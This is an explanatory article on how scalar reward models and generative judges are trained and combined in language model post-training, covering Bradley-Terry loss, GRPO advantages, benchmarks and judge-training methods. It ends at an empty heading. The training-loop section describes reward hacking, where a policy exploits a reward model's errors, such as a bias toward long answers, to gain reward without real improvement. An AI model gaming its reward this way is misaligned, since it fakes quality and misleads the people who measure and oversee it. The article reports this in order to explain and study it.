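# Combining scalar reward models with generative judges in language model training

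## What are scalar reward models and generative judges?

Developers build a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large amount of text. Post-training then trains it to answer questions and follow instructions. Much of post-training uses rewards, which are numbers that rate the model's responses. An algorithm uses these rewards to make highly rated responses more likely.

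A reward model is any model that supplies those ratings. A scalar reward model reads a prompt and a response and returns one number. A generative judge is a language model that writes an assessment before giving a verdict. Papers also call scalar reward models "discriminative" or "classic", and judges "generative reward models" or "LLM-as-a-judge".

### Why a learned reward

For some tasks, a short program can do the rating by running unit tests on code or comparing the last line of a solution with the known answer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, point out that such checkers need problems with an accessible right answer. These checkers also tend to give one verdict at the end, without showing where a long solution went wrong.

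Most of what people ask of a language model, such as a condolence letter or an explanation for a child, can't be checked against a correct answer or with an automated test. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the use of human feedback to such hard-to-specify problems. People often cannot put their preferences into words, let alone code, but they can usually pick the better of two answers. A preference pair records one such choice as two responses to the same prompt and a label for the better one. A reward model trained on many pairs can rate responses that no person has read, which matters because training produces far more responses than people could read.

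### The training loop

The language model in training goes by the name of policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, describes a wide range of methods with one scheme, in which a language model generates, a reward model evaluates and a learning strategy acts on the result. In reinforcement learning, one turn of the loop goes like this:

1. The policy receives a prompt and samples one or more responses. Sampling involves chance, so the same prompt yields different responses.
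2. The reward model scores each response.
3. An algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that well-scored responses become more probable and badly scored ones less so.

The next turn starts from the adjusted policy. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) note in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that as the policy changes, its outputs move steadily further from the text the reward model was trained on, so the reward model has to extrapolate. The policy can also learn to exploit any errors the reward model makes on this unfamiliar text. If a reward model overrates long answers, for example, the policy drifts towards long answers. This is called reward hacking, where the policy gains reward without the improvement that the reward was meant to measure.

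### One prompt, two scorers

Suppose a user asks a model, "Why is the sky blue? Explain it to a ten-year-old." Response A explains that sunlight contains every colour and that air scatters blue light more than red, so blue light reaches the eye from all over the sky. Response B is warmer and livelier, but it says the sky is blue because it reflects the sea.

A scalar reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. If it scores response A at 1.2 and response B at 0.4 for the same prompt, it ranks A higher. The scores have no unit and no natural zero. The usual training loss, the Bradley-Terry loss, only pushes the preferred response's score above the other's, so a score of 1.2 means little without another response's score to compare it with.

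A generative judge reads the prompt and both responses, then writes an assessment, called the critique, followed by a verdict. It might write in the critique that response A gives the correct cause in words a child would know, while response B is friendlier but gives a false cause. Its verdict would then be that response A is better.

Both scorers picked A here, but only the judge's output includes a reason that someone could check. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example of what a score without a reason can hide. A scalar model scored three one-sentence explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The correct one, which mentions quantum superposition, got 4.48. A copy with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes it wrong, got 4.47. A longer version of the wrong sentence got 4.66. The researchers attributed the last score to length, but they had to infer this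 by comparing the texts because the model gave only a number.

A generative judge can write a plausible critique and still pick the wrong response, or pick the better response for a bad reason, so a critique does not prove that the judgment is sound.

### Pointwise and pairwise scoring

In the example, the scalar model scored one response at a time (pointwise scoring) and the judge compared two (pairwise scoring). *JudgeStealer* (2026) makes clear that either kind of scorer can supply either kind of judgment. Comparing two scalar scores gives a pairwise preference, and a judge can rate a single response if prompted to. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) describes the common version of single-response judging, in which the judge assigns a number on a fixed scale such as 1 to 10.

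The choice between pointwise scoring and pairwise comparison affects how much compute ranking takes. Ranking eight responses pointwise takes eight scores, while comparing every pair takes 28 judgments, or 56 if the judge evaluates each pair in both orders. Using both orders is often worthwhile because many judges tend to favour whichever response comes first (or second), regardless of content.

### The backbone and its two heads

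The two scorers have similar architectures. A language model consists mostly of a stack of layers, called the backbone, that turns each input token into a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The last token's hidden state can carry information about the whole input. A head is a comparatively small layer on top of the backbone that turns a hidden state into an output.

The ordinary head, called the language head, converts the last hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next. A generative judge writes its critique this way, so a critique of 300 tokens takes 300 successive steps.

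A reward head converts the last hidden state into one number instead. In its simplest form it multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results:

r = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

Here h is the hidden state, w the weights and r the reward. Developers usually make a scalar reward model by replacing an existing language model's language head with a reward head and training the result on preference pairs. The model then scores a text in a single forward pass, which is one run through its layers, without generating text token by token.

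Nothing forces a choice between the heads. One backbone can carry both, and some of the combined designs rest on that fact.

### From scores to updates

Whether a raw score of 0.4 is good depends on what else the policy could have written for the same prompt. Training algorithms therefore use the advantage, which is how much better a response scored than some baseline. The update makes a response more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative, and the size of the advantage determines the strength of the update.

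Older methods train an additional network, the value function, to estimate the baseline. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which comes from the DeepSeekMath paper of 2024, does without it. As *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains, the policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, a reward model scores them all, and the group itself provides the comparison. This saves a good deal of memory. The formula, which *Part I* (2025) gives in a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, is

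advantage of response i = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the policy generated four answers about the blue sky, and the scalar model scored them 1.2, 0.4, 0.9 and −0.1. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so the advantages are roughly 1.21, −0.40, 0.61 and −1.41. Training makes the answer that scored 0.4 less likely, even though its score is positive, because it is below the mean. Adding 10 to all four scores would not change the advantages. If all four scores were equal, every advantage would be zero, and the group would provide no training signal about which answer to prefer.

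The full GRPO objective also limits how much the policy can change in one update and penalizes it for diverging from a reference model, typically the policy before this training began.

Reward models can also be used without updating the policy. In best-of-N, the policy samples N responses and the program keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. With the four scores above and N = 4, the user gets the answer that scored 1.2. Best-of-N is a convenient way to test a reward model because it needs no training run, but it is a less demanding test than training because the policy is fixed and cannot learn to exploit the reward model.

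### Rubrics

A scalar reward model learns what makes a response good from preference pairs, and nobody can read or edit the learned criteria afterwards. A generative judge can take written instructions, the most structured form of which is a rubric, a list of criteria for grading a response, often with weights. A rubric for the sky prompt might give three points for naming scattering as the cause, two for using vocabulary that a ten-year-old knows, and one for staying under a hundred words. The judge checks the response against each criterion, and a formula turns the results into a score.

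People write some rubrics and language models write others. Either way, a policy can satisfy every item in a rubric and still neglect whatever the rubric leaves out.

### The tests

Six benchmarks recur in comparisons of reward models. Four of them test the scorer directly, on responses whose ranking is already known:

- RewardBench consists of prompts with one chosen and one rejected response, in chat, safety and reasoning. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, count a win when the chosen response gets the higher score, so guessing earns 50%.
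- RewardBench 2, by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, has 1,865 prompts in six domains and mostly asks for the one right response among four, which lowers the guessing rate to 25%. A special set, Ties, has several equally right answers ("Name a color of the rainbow") and tests whether a model avoids strong preferences among them.
- RM-Bench, the source of the Schrödinger's cat example, pairs a correct response with a subtly wrong one and writes each in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Easy accuracy covers the pairs in which the correct response has the more elaborate style, normal accuracy those in which the styles match, and hard accuracy those in which the wrong response has the more elaborate style.
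- JudgeBench contains 350 pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, each with one objectively correct response and one with subtle errors. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, show each pair to a judge in both orders and mark contradictory verdicts as wrong.

These are not museum pieces: *JudgeProfile* (2026) ran recent judges on JudgeBench, RM-Bench and RewardBench 2.

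The other two benchmarks test a policy, and so they bear on a reward model only through the policy that it helped to train:

- Arena-Hard has 500 difficult prompts that Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, selected from real user queries. A judge compares the policy's answers with those of a baseline model.
- AlpacaEval reports how often a judge prefers the policy's answers to a baseline's on 805 instructions. Because the judge favoured long answers, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, added a version that estimates the win rate as if both answers had the same length.

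Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval use one language model to grade another. If the benchmark's judge shares a bias with the reward model used to train a policy, and the policy has learned to exploit that bias, it will score higher than its quality warrants.

### Why combine them, and how

*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes scalar reward models as requiring little compute but giving no explicit account of why one response is better than another. Their output also suits the existing training loop, since the algorithm needs a number.

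People can read a judge's critique, and they can change its instructions or give it a rubric without retraining it. Its main drawback is that it is slower than a scalar model. For a training step with 1,000 prompts and eight responses to each, a scalar model needs 8,000 forward passes, while a judge that writes 300 tokens about each response has to generate 2.4 million tokens. A judge's verdict can also change with the wording of its instructions or with random sampling. *RRC* (2026) points out that judges typically learn to express comparisons, which must be converted into numbers before the policy can learn from them.

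Researchers have tried to get the benefits of both in four ways.

One way to combine the two is to put them in a single model. The backbone has both a language head and a reward head. The language head generates a critique, and the reward head takes the response and the critique as input and outputs a number. Wu calls such designs "semi-scalar". *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) uses a close variant with two copies of the model, one to generate the reasoning and the other to score.

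Another way to combine them is routing, in which the scalar model scores every response and only the doubtful comparisons go to the judge. Scores of 1.2 and 0.4 might be accepted as they are, while 0.7 and 0.6 would go to the judge for a critique. This keeps most of the speed, provided that the comparisons the scalar model gets wrong are the ones with close scores. The wrong Schrödinger's cat answer that won on length suggests that this may not always be true.

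Scalar reward models and generative judges can also check each other. A judge trained only on whether it picked the better response has no direct incentive to write a sound critique, so a second model can score the critique.

The remaining method trains the policy on a weighted sum of a judge's rubric score and a scalar reward model's score for the same response. It is the easiest of the four to build, but the weights must be chosen carefully. Only the rubric score is bounded, so whichever score varies more across a group of responses can almost entirely determine the advantage.

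## How is a scalar reward head trained, and what does its score mean?

Developers usually train a reward head with a loss that depends only on the difference between two scores, and most limits on what a score can mean follow from this.

### Replacing the language head

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes the language head as a matrix with one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying this matrix by the hidden state gives each token a raw score for coming next. The reward head that replaces it produces a single number, so it needs only one row. If the hidden state has 4,096 entries and the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, the language head has about 524 million weights and the reward head has 4,096. OpenAI made this replacement for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*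 (2022), and it is still the common design.

The model processes text from left to right, so only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole response. Programs often pad short texts with filler so that all texts in a batch have the same length, and the code has to find the last real token, as Lambert explains. Training adjusts both the head and the backbone, which usually comes from a model that can already follow instructions. The hidden state therefore comes to carry information about quality that the head, a single row of weights, could hardly extract otherwise. Developers usually stop after one pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

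### The Bradley-Terry loss

A preference pair contains no target score. An annotator who prefers response A to response B has not said that A deserves 1.2, so training needs an assumption that connects scores to choices. The usual one comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published a model of paired comparisons in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength and assumes that people choose an item with a probability equal to its share of the two strengths. Writing the strength as e^r lets the score r be any number, positive or negative:

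P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

Dividing the top and bottom by e^(r_A), as in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), leaves only the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability and turns zero into 0.5. Training looks for the parameters that make the annotators' recorded choices most probable. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the remaining step: multiply the probabilities of all the choices, then take the negative logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. Each pair contributes

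loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

In the blue-sky example, A scored 1.2 and B scored 0.4, a difference of 0.8. Since σ(0.8) is 0.69, the model predicts that people would choose A 69% of the time. If the annotator chose A, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37; if the annotator chose B, the loss is −log 0.31, or 1.17, and the update is stronger.

The loss shrinks as the score gap grows but never reaches zero. If all the labels agree, training can widen the gap indefinitely. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes the resulting failure, in which the predicted probabilities converge to 1 and no longer match people's preferences. The paper adds a penalty that makes the best gap finite.

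### What the loss leaves undetermined

Adding 5 to both scores gives 6.2 and 5.4, but the difference is still 0.8, so the probability and loss are still 0.69 and 0.37. Doubling both scores, by contrast, widens the difference to 1.6 and raises the probability to 0.83. Preference data can therefore determine how far apart two scores should be, but no amount of it can determine where zero is.

The added constant can also vary from prompt to prompt, because each preference pair compares responses to the same prompt. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) write in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* that if r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, then r(x, y) + s(x) fits the data equally well for any function s. A reward model could score good poems around 6 and good proofs around −2 without increasing its training loss. The offsets probably vary less than the formula allows,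 because one network scores every prompt, but the loss doesn't constrain them.

Offsets between prompts don't affect GRPO, since it subtracts the group's mean, but they matter when someone uses a single score. A rule such as "keep every response that scores above 2" would partly select for prompts with high offsets. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) says that uses that depend on calibrated confidence, such as safety filters, need an additional layer to convert scores into probabilities. Some developers subtract a running mean from the scores during training, which corrects the overall level but not the differences between prompts.

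The free constant also makes it hard to measure how uncertain a score is. One common approach is to train several models and check how closely their scores match. Suppose three models score response A at 1.2, 6.2 and −3.8, and response B at 0.4, 5.4 and −4.6. A's scores span 10 points, yet all three models place A exactly 0.8 above B. Xu and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty of a pointwise Bradley-Terry score is ill-defined, since a large spread may reflect real uncertainty or just different constants. The constant cancels in the gap between two responses' scores, so a system that consults a judge in uncertain cases should measure the uncertainty of the gap.

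Bradley-Terry also assumes that preferences form a consistent ranking. A reward model that scores A above B and B above C must score A above C, but people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* adds that Bradley-Terry has no outcome for a tie and reduces all the qualities of a response to one number.

### Other ways to train the head

A pairwise preference model removes the free constant by scoring both responses together, so there is no individual score to shift. The prompt and the two responses are joined into one text, and the head outputs a single number p, an estimate of the score difference. The loss is −log σ(p), with the preferred response placed first. The resulting preferences may not form a consistent ranking. The order of the responses can also affect the output, so Xu and colleagues train on each pair in both orders, with the label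 flipped. Their model can still train a policy, using a response's average lead over the others in its group as its advantage, but pairwise scoring requires more comparisons.

The loss can also use the strength of each preference. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators marked the preferred response as slightly better (1), better (2) or much better (3). A margin loss subtracts this strength, m, from the score difference inside the sigmoid, which pushes the model towards a gap of roughly m or more. A scaled loss instead multiplies the ordinary loss by m, as if the pair occurred m times in the data. For a "much better" pair in which the preferred response scores 1.2 and the other scores 0.4, the ordinary loss is 0.37, the margin loss is 2.31 and the scaled loss is 1.11.

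Regression trains the head on individual responses instead of pairs. Annotators rate each response on a fixed scale, and training minimizes the squared error between the head's output and the rating. The head can also have several outputs, one for each rated quality. If annotators use the scale consistently, a score of 3 means the same thing for every prompt. The uncertainty of a single score is also well defined. But good ratings are scarcer than preferences, and they are coarse. In the *HelpSteer2-Preference* data, annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

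Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, compared these losses on the same prompts and responses, with 6,766 training pairs and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the starting point:

| Training method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with margin | 91.5 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
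| Scaled Bradley-Terry, starting from the regression model | 93.7 |

The differences are small and come from one benchmark on which all five models were near the top. Still, the last row suggests that ratings and preferences carry somewhat different information. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) kept the scaled loss for its 70-billion-parameter models.

### Are the predicted probabilities right?

A single score has no fixed meaning, but the sigmoid turns the difference between two responses' scores into a probability that one is preferred to the other. Researchers can check these probabilities against actual preferences. A model is calibrated if the responses it gives a 69% chance of being preferred are preferred 69% of the time.

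*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) measured this on RewardBench 2, where the scorer has to find the best of four responses. The researchers used the extension of Bradley-Terry to larger sets, in which a response's chance of being best is e^r for that response divided by the sum of e^r for all four. Scores of 1.2, 0.4, 0.9 and −0.1 give chances of about 41%, 18%, 30% and 11%. They then sorted the predictions into bins and compared the average predicted probability in each bin with how often the predictions were right.

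Accurate models tended to be well calibrated, though the correlation was imperfect. It was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest this is because safety and relevance are matters of degree, while one slip can ruin a calculation. The loss fits the model to people's choices, but the benchmark mostly tests for a right answer. A model that predicted people's choices perfectly could therefore look miscalibrated on the benchmark wherever people often prefer a wrong answer. The study does not establish how much poor calibration harms a policy.

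*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger distortion in a different setting. The researchers started with a language model that accurately predicted the probabilities of 12 possible outcomes when a simulated robot arm pushed a cube. They then trained it on comparisons in which a truthful judge picked whichever of two candidate outcomes was closer to what had happened. In the main experiment, the probability it assigned to outcomes that never occurred in the simulation rose from 0.8% to 39% in one run and 43% in another.

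More comparisons didn't help because the loss rewarded the wrong thing. An outcome that never happens can still be closer to the truth than its rival, so it wins comparisons and gains probability. Training on the same comparisons with a loss that accounted for the judge's rule avoided this distortion. Shi and colleagues applied Bradley-Terry to a language model's own event probabilities, not to a reward head, so their numbers don't carry over to reward models. But the reason for the failure is still relevant, because how often a candidate wins comparisons differs from how likely it is to be true.

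### Scores of unfinished responses

The reward head can produce a score at every token, but ordinary training uses only the score at the last token. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) tested whether the earlier scores are informative by having reward models pick the better of two responses from only the first half of each. Standard models were right 48% to 60% of the time, depending on the backbone, compared with 50% for guessing.

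Temporally coherent reward modeling adds two penalties to the Bradley-Terry loss: the squared difference between the score at each token and the final score, and the squared difference between the scores at neighbouring tokens. Both penalties hold the later score fixed, so training pulls earlier scores towards later ones. The mean minimizes expected squared error, so the score partway through a response should approach the average final score of responses that begin that way.

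With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 backbone, accuracy on half-responses rose from 60.1% to 88.9%, while accuracy on full responses stayed about the same (93.5% and 93.6%). Half-response accuracy rose from 51.1% to 84.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 52.3% to 57.6% for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. In one example, a list of Fibonacci numbers had 10 where 8 belonged, and the score dropped sharply at the mistake.

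A value function also estimates the final reward from an unfinished response. Nikulkov therefore used one frozen model as both reward model and value function in PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm that needs both. This cut peak GPU memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%, and the policy reached comparable reward scores. However, the intermediate scores are only approximate averages, and they depend on who or what finishes the response. For a policy that recovers well from mistakes, the score after a bad start should be higher than the training data implies.

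### How far better data goes

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) kept the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and focused on the data. They collected 40 million preference pairs, trained the main models on a curated 26 million, and ran some experiments on an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs.

The team curated the pairs in two stages. In the first, annotators labelled pairs under detailed guidelines, using search engines and language models to check facts and code. Language models then labelled more pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in their prompts. Over eight rounds, the team trained a reward model, found its mistakes on the human-labelled set and fetched new pairs similar to those it got wrong. This stage produced about a million pairs. The paper reports that humans verified fewer than 500,000 of them, but its stated pace of 2,000 to 3,000 annotations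 a week for nine months suggests a number closer to 100,000.

The second stage used no people. The team trained a separate reward model on only the human-verified pairs. They kept a pair from the remaining public data if its label agreed with that model and with either the language-model judges or the best first-stage reward model.

The resulting 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, against 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. An experimental version scored 88.6 after the team added discarded pairs with their labels reversed. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the wrong response has the more elaborate style, the main model scored 86.5%, compared with 49.3% for the team's previous model of the same size. Much of the bias toward elaborate style that people had blamed on scalar models evidently came from their training data.

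Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the starting set brought almost no gain, while training on 290,000 curated pairs was enough to produce a model that beat the earlier 70-billion-parameter one. In a single-round test, filtering by language models without human guidance added 0.1 points, while human curation added 2.3. Human labels raised the average by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, and by 3.2 points when they had the full guidelines and tools.

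Jumps this large could mean that benchmark material got into the training data. Liu and colleagues removed pairs that shared long word sequences with benchmark prompts and found no contamination in a stricter check, although such checks can miss paraphrases. The backbone also made a difference, since a Qwen3 model of the same size averaged only 79.3 when trained on the same data. The gains carried over to policy training. A Llama 3.1 8B policy scored 20.8 on the original Arena-Hard after training with the new 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model, compared with 9.7 with its predecessor.

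In 2025, models that reason before answering still had an advantage on parts of JudgeBench. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, averaged 86.2%, while the main Skywork model, which is a scalar reward model, averaged 80.0%. The Skywork model was ahead on knowledge, 76.6% to 67.5%, and slightly ahead on mathematics. On coding, o3-mini got every pair right, compared with 78.6% for the Skywork model.

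## How is a generative judge trained?

A generative judge keeps its language head, so developers can train it with the methods they use for any other language model. However, they usually lack critiques to train it on, because a preference pair records which response is better but rarely why. Training methods differ mainly in where the critiques come from and how developers choose which ones to encourage.

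### Prompting an untrained model

The first judges were general-purpose models prompted to write a critique and then a marker, such as "A" or "B", that a program can read. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so there is no training objective.

Judges are much more accurate when they write a critique before the verdict. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a collection of preference pairs for general instructions. The model agreed with the labels 52.25% of the time when it gave its verdict immediately, barely better than guessing. It agreed 67.75% of the time when it reasoned first and the researchers took the majority of 32 verdicts. Models trained on UltraFeedback's labels reached 73% to 74%.

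An untrained judge applies standards from its earlier training, and these may not match the labels. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked for the names of two ocean animals. The untrained judge preferred a response that listed three, because it was more detailed. After training, the judge chose the response that listed two.

### Imitating written critiques

The most direct way to train a judge is supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to reproduce critiques that someone else wrote. If a critique consists of the tokens c₁ to c_T and ends in the verdict v, the loss is

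loss = −[log p(c₁ | input) + log p(c₂ | input, c₁) + … + log p(v | input, c₁ … c_T)]

The judge's input contains the instructions, the prompt and both responses. Every output token has equal weight in the training loss. If the critique is 300 tokens long, the verdict contributes only one of 301 terms, so the judge mostly learns how to word a critique.

Some early critique models learned from critiques written by people. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) point out in *Generative Verifiers* that collecting such critiques gets more expensive and difficult as models become more capable than the people who check them. The usual substitute is a stronger language model, but its critiques can be a poor fit for the model trained to imitate them. When Mahan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B entirely on critiques by GPT-4, it scored 62.6% on UltraFeedback and 70.5% on RewardBench. It scored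 68.6% and 77.3% when fine-tuned instead on only those of its own critiques that reached the right verdict.

The researchers suspect that the judge learned to write like the other model on familiar prompts but could not do so on new ones. GPT-4's critiques were still a good starting point. After one round of training on them and two more on its own critiques, the judge reached 71.7% and 78.3%, the best results in that comparison.

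### Training on the verdict word

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues trained judges of mathematical solutions with ordinary next-token prediction. The judge reads a problem, a solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The loss is −log p(Yes) if the solution is correct and −log p(No) if it is wrong. The probability of "Yes" is the score, so this judge produces a number without a reward head.

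On its own, this change made little difference. The judge performed about as well as a scalar model trained to classify the same solutions, or slightly better. The larger gains came from having the judge write a critique before the question. Since one critique may contain a mistake, the researchers sampled 32 and averaged the results:

score = average over critiques of p(Yes | problem, solution, critique)

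In one problem, two streaming services cost $10 each, with 20% off for buying both. The solution treated $10 as the price of both services together, so its total was $8 instead of $16. The scalar model scored it 0.999, but the judge's critiques identified the mistake and lowered the score to 0.0015.

Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the training critiques with access to a correct reference solution. The researchers discarded critiques with the wrong verdict and left the reference solution out of the judge's training input. Training on several critiques per solution worked better than training on one, possibly because their errors partly cancelled out. The judge also improved when the training data included correct solutions for it to imitate, though too many of them made it worse.

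### Preferring critiques that reach the right verdict

Training a judge on its own critiques avoids the mismatch with another model's writing. Mahan and colleagues did this with STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), which keeps the critiques that reach the right verdict and fine-tunes the model on them. The resulting judge scored 67.4% on UltraFeedback, no better than the untrained judge.

Their other version also used the failures. For each preference pair, they matched a critique that reached the right verdict with one that reached the wrong verdict, and trained the judge to prefer the first. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model:

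loss = −log σ(β [log(p(right) / p_ref(right)) − log(p(wrong) / p_ref(wrong))])

Here p(right) is the judge's probability of writing the whole critique with the right verdict, p_ref is the same probability for a copy of the judge frozen before training, and β is a scaling constant. The formula is the Bradley-Terry loss with each critique's score replaced by β times the log of p/p_ref, the factor by which training has changed the critique's probability.

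At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is −log σ(0), or 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the right critique and halves that of the wrong one, the difference inside the brackets becomes 1.39 and the loss falls to 0.63.

This judge scored 73.9% on UltraFeedback, level with models trained only to predict the verdict. On RewardBench, which was less similar to its training data, it scored 81.9%, compared with 78.9% for a judge trained on the verdict word alone and 77.8% for the untrained judge.

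### Planning the evaluation first

A good critique of an essay looks quite different from a good critique of a proof. Early developers handled this by writing separate instructions for each kind of task. EvalPlanner, which Saha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, introduced, has the judge work out its own procedure. The judge writes a plan, carries it out on the two responses and then gives its verdict:

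p(verdict) = Σ over plans and executions of p(plan | prompt) × p(execution | plan, prompt, responses) × p(verdict | execution, plan, prompt, responses)

The plan, which sets out what a good answer needs, depends only on the prompt. When generating training data, the model writes the plan before receiving either response, which makes it harder to tailor the criteria to favour one of them.

In one example, the prompt described a French pub and asked only for its name and type. The judge planned to check for the two attributes, verify their values and look for unrequested information. It noted that both responses left out the word "French", then chose Response B because Response A added the location and price range.

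Saha and colleagues trained a judge on about 22,000 preference pairs that needed no human labels. For general prompts, a model altered the instruction, and its answer to the altered version became the rejected response. For mathematics, the rejected response was one with a wrong final answer. The judge wrote five plans for each prompt and carried out each plan eight times, four times with each ordering of the two responses. Saha and colleagues first fine-tuned the judge on critiques that reached the right verdict, then ran two rounds of DPO, the second on new critiques from the updated judge.

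In a smaller test with 2,500 mathematics prompts, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 84.0% on RewardBench before judge training. Training it on verdicts alone raised the score to 86.2%. Fine-tuning it on plans and executions raised the score to 86.8%, and adding DPO raised it to 90.5%. The fine-tuned model scored 86.8% with free-form plans and 83.9% with plans that had to be a list of criteria.

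The paper credits DPO with improving both the plans and their execution. But in its formula, the two critiques in each training pair share the same plan, so the plan's probability cancels out of the loss. Most of the DPO gain therefore probably came from better execution.

### Rewarding the right verdict

By 2025, researchers were training judges with reinforcement learning, treating the judge as the policy. The judge samples several critiques of the same preference pair, and a program compares each critique's verdict with the label, so no second model is needed to assess the judge's output.

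Suppose the reward is 1 for the right verdict, 0 for the wrong one and −1 if the program cannot find a verdict in the required format. The judge writes four critiques of the two blue-sky responses, where A is correct and B blames the sea:

| Critique | Verdict | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| B gives a false cause | A | 1 | 0.90 |
| A is longer, so it is better | A | 1 | 0.90 |
| B is warmer and suits a child | B | 0 | −0.30 |
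| Discusses both and never decides | none | −1 | −1.51 |

GRPO computes the advantages using the mean reward, 0.25, and the standard deviation, about 0.83. The update then makes every token of the first two critiques more probable and every token of the other two less probable, pushing hardest against the critique that broke the format. The second critique is reinforced as strongly as the first, even though it gives a bad reason.

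Four equal rewards would have given no training signal, so developers often select pairs on which the judge is sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward of 1 for the right verdict and −1 for anything else. Before reinforcement learning, the judge imitates about 8,700 critiques by stronger models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which already teaches it the format. The judge is prompted to sort each task into chat or reasoning. For chat, it writes a weighted rubric and applies it. For reasoning, it solves the problem itself before looking for mistakes in the responses.

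The 32-billion-parameter starting model scored 85.8% on RewardBench. Reinforcement learning alone raised this to 89.5%, and adding the instructions about rubrics and task types raised it to 90.8%. Adding the borrowed critiques at the start of training brought the score to 91.4%. The critiques also made training steadier. In a run without them on a 14-billion-parameter model, the reward dropped sharply near the end.

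A judge fine-tuned on the same full dataset to give only the answer came close on RewardBench, with 90.9%. It did much worse on RMB, a benchmark of varied real-world tasks, where it scored 65.9% against 73.0%. Researchers still study answer-only training, and *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares it with reinforcement learning on critiques.

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a judge with a reward of 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one. The team also tried a negative reward for wrong verdicts, which lowered the 8-billion-parameter judge's RM-Bench score from 73.4% to 70.8% but raised its JudgeBench score from 42.0% to 44.9%. GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, so 1 and 0 produce the same advantages as 1 and −1. These differences may therefore be mostly chance variation between training runs.

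A more consequential variant rewards the judge only if it is right with the responses in both orders. On JudgeBench, which applies the same rule, the 8-billion-parameter judge scored 36.6% after training on one random order, 42.0% after training on both, and 45.4% with the stricter reward. The researchers also trained a pointwise version from the same pairs. It scored each response separately and was rewarded when it gave the better response the higher score.

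J1 was trained on the same synthetic preference pairs as EvalPlanner, so comparing them is a fair test of reinforcement learning against two rounds of DPO. At 70 billion parameters, J1 scored higher on JudgeBench (60.0% to 56.6%) but slightly lower on RewardBench (93.3% to 93.8%). During training, J1 learned to list criteria, write its own reference answer and recheck its conclusions. Much later work has used reinforcement learning to get longer critiques. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) criticizes this trend, arguing that the best way to reason depends on the task.

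### Comparing its own analyses

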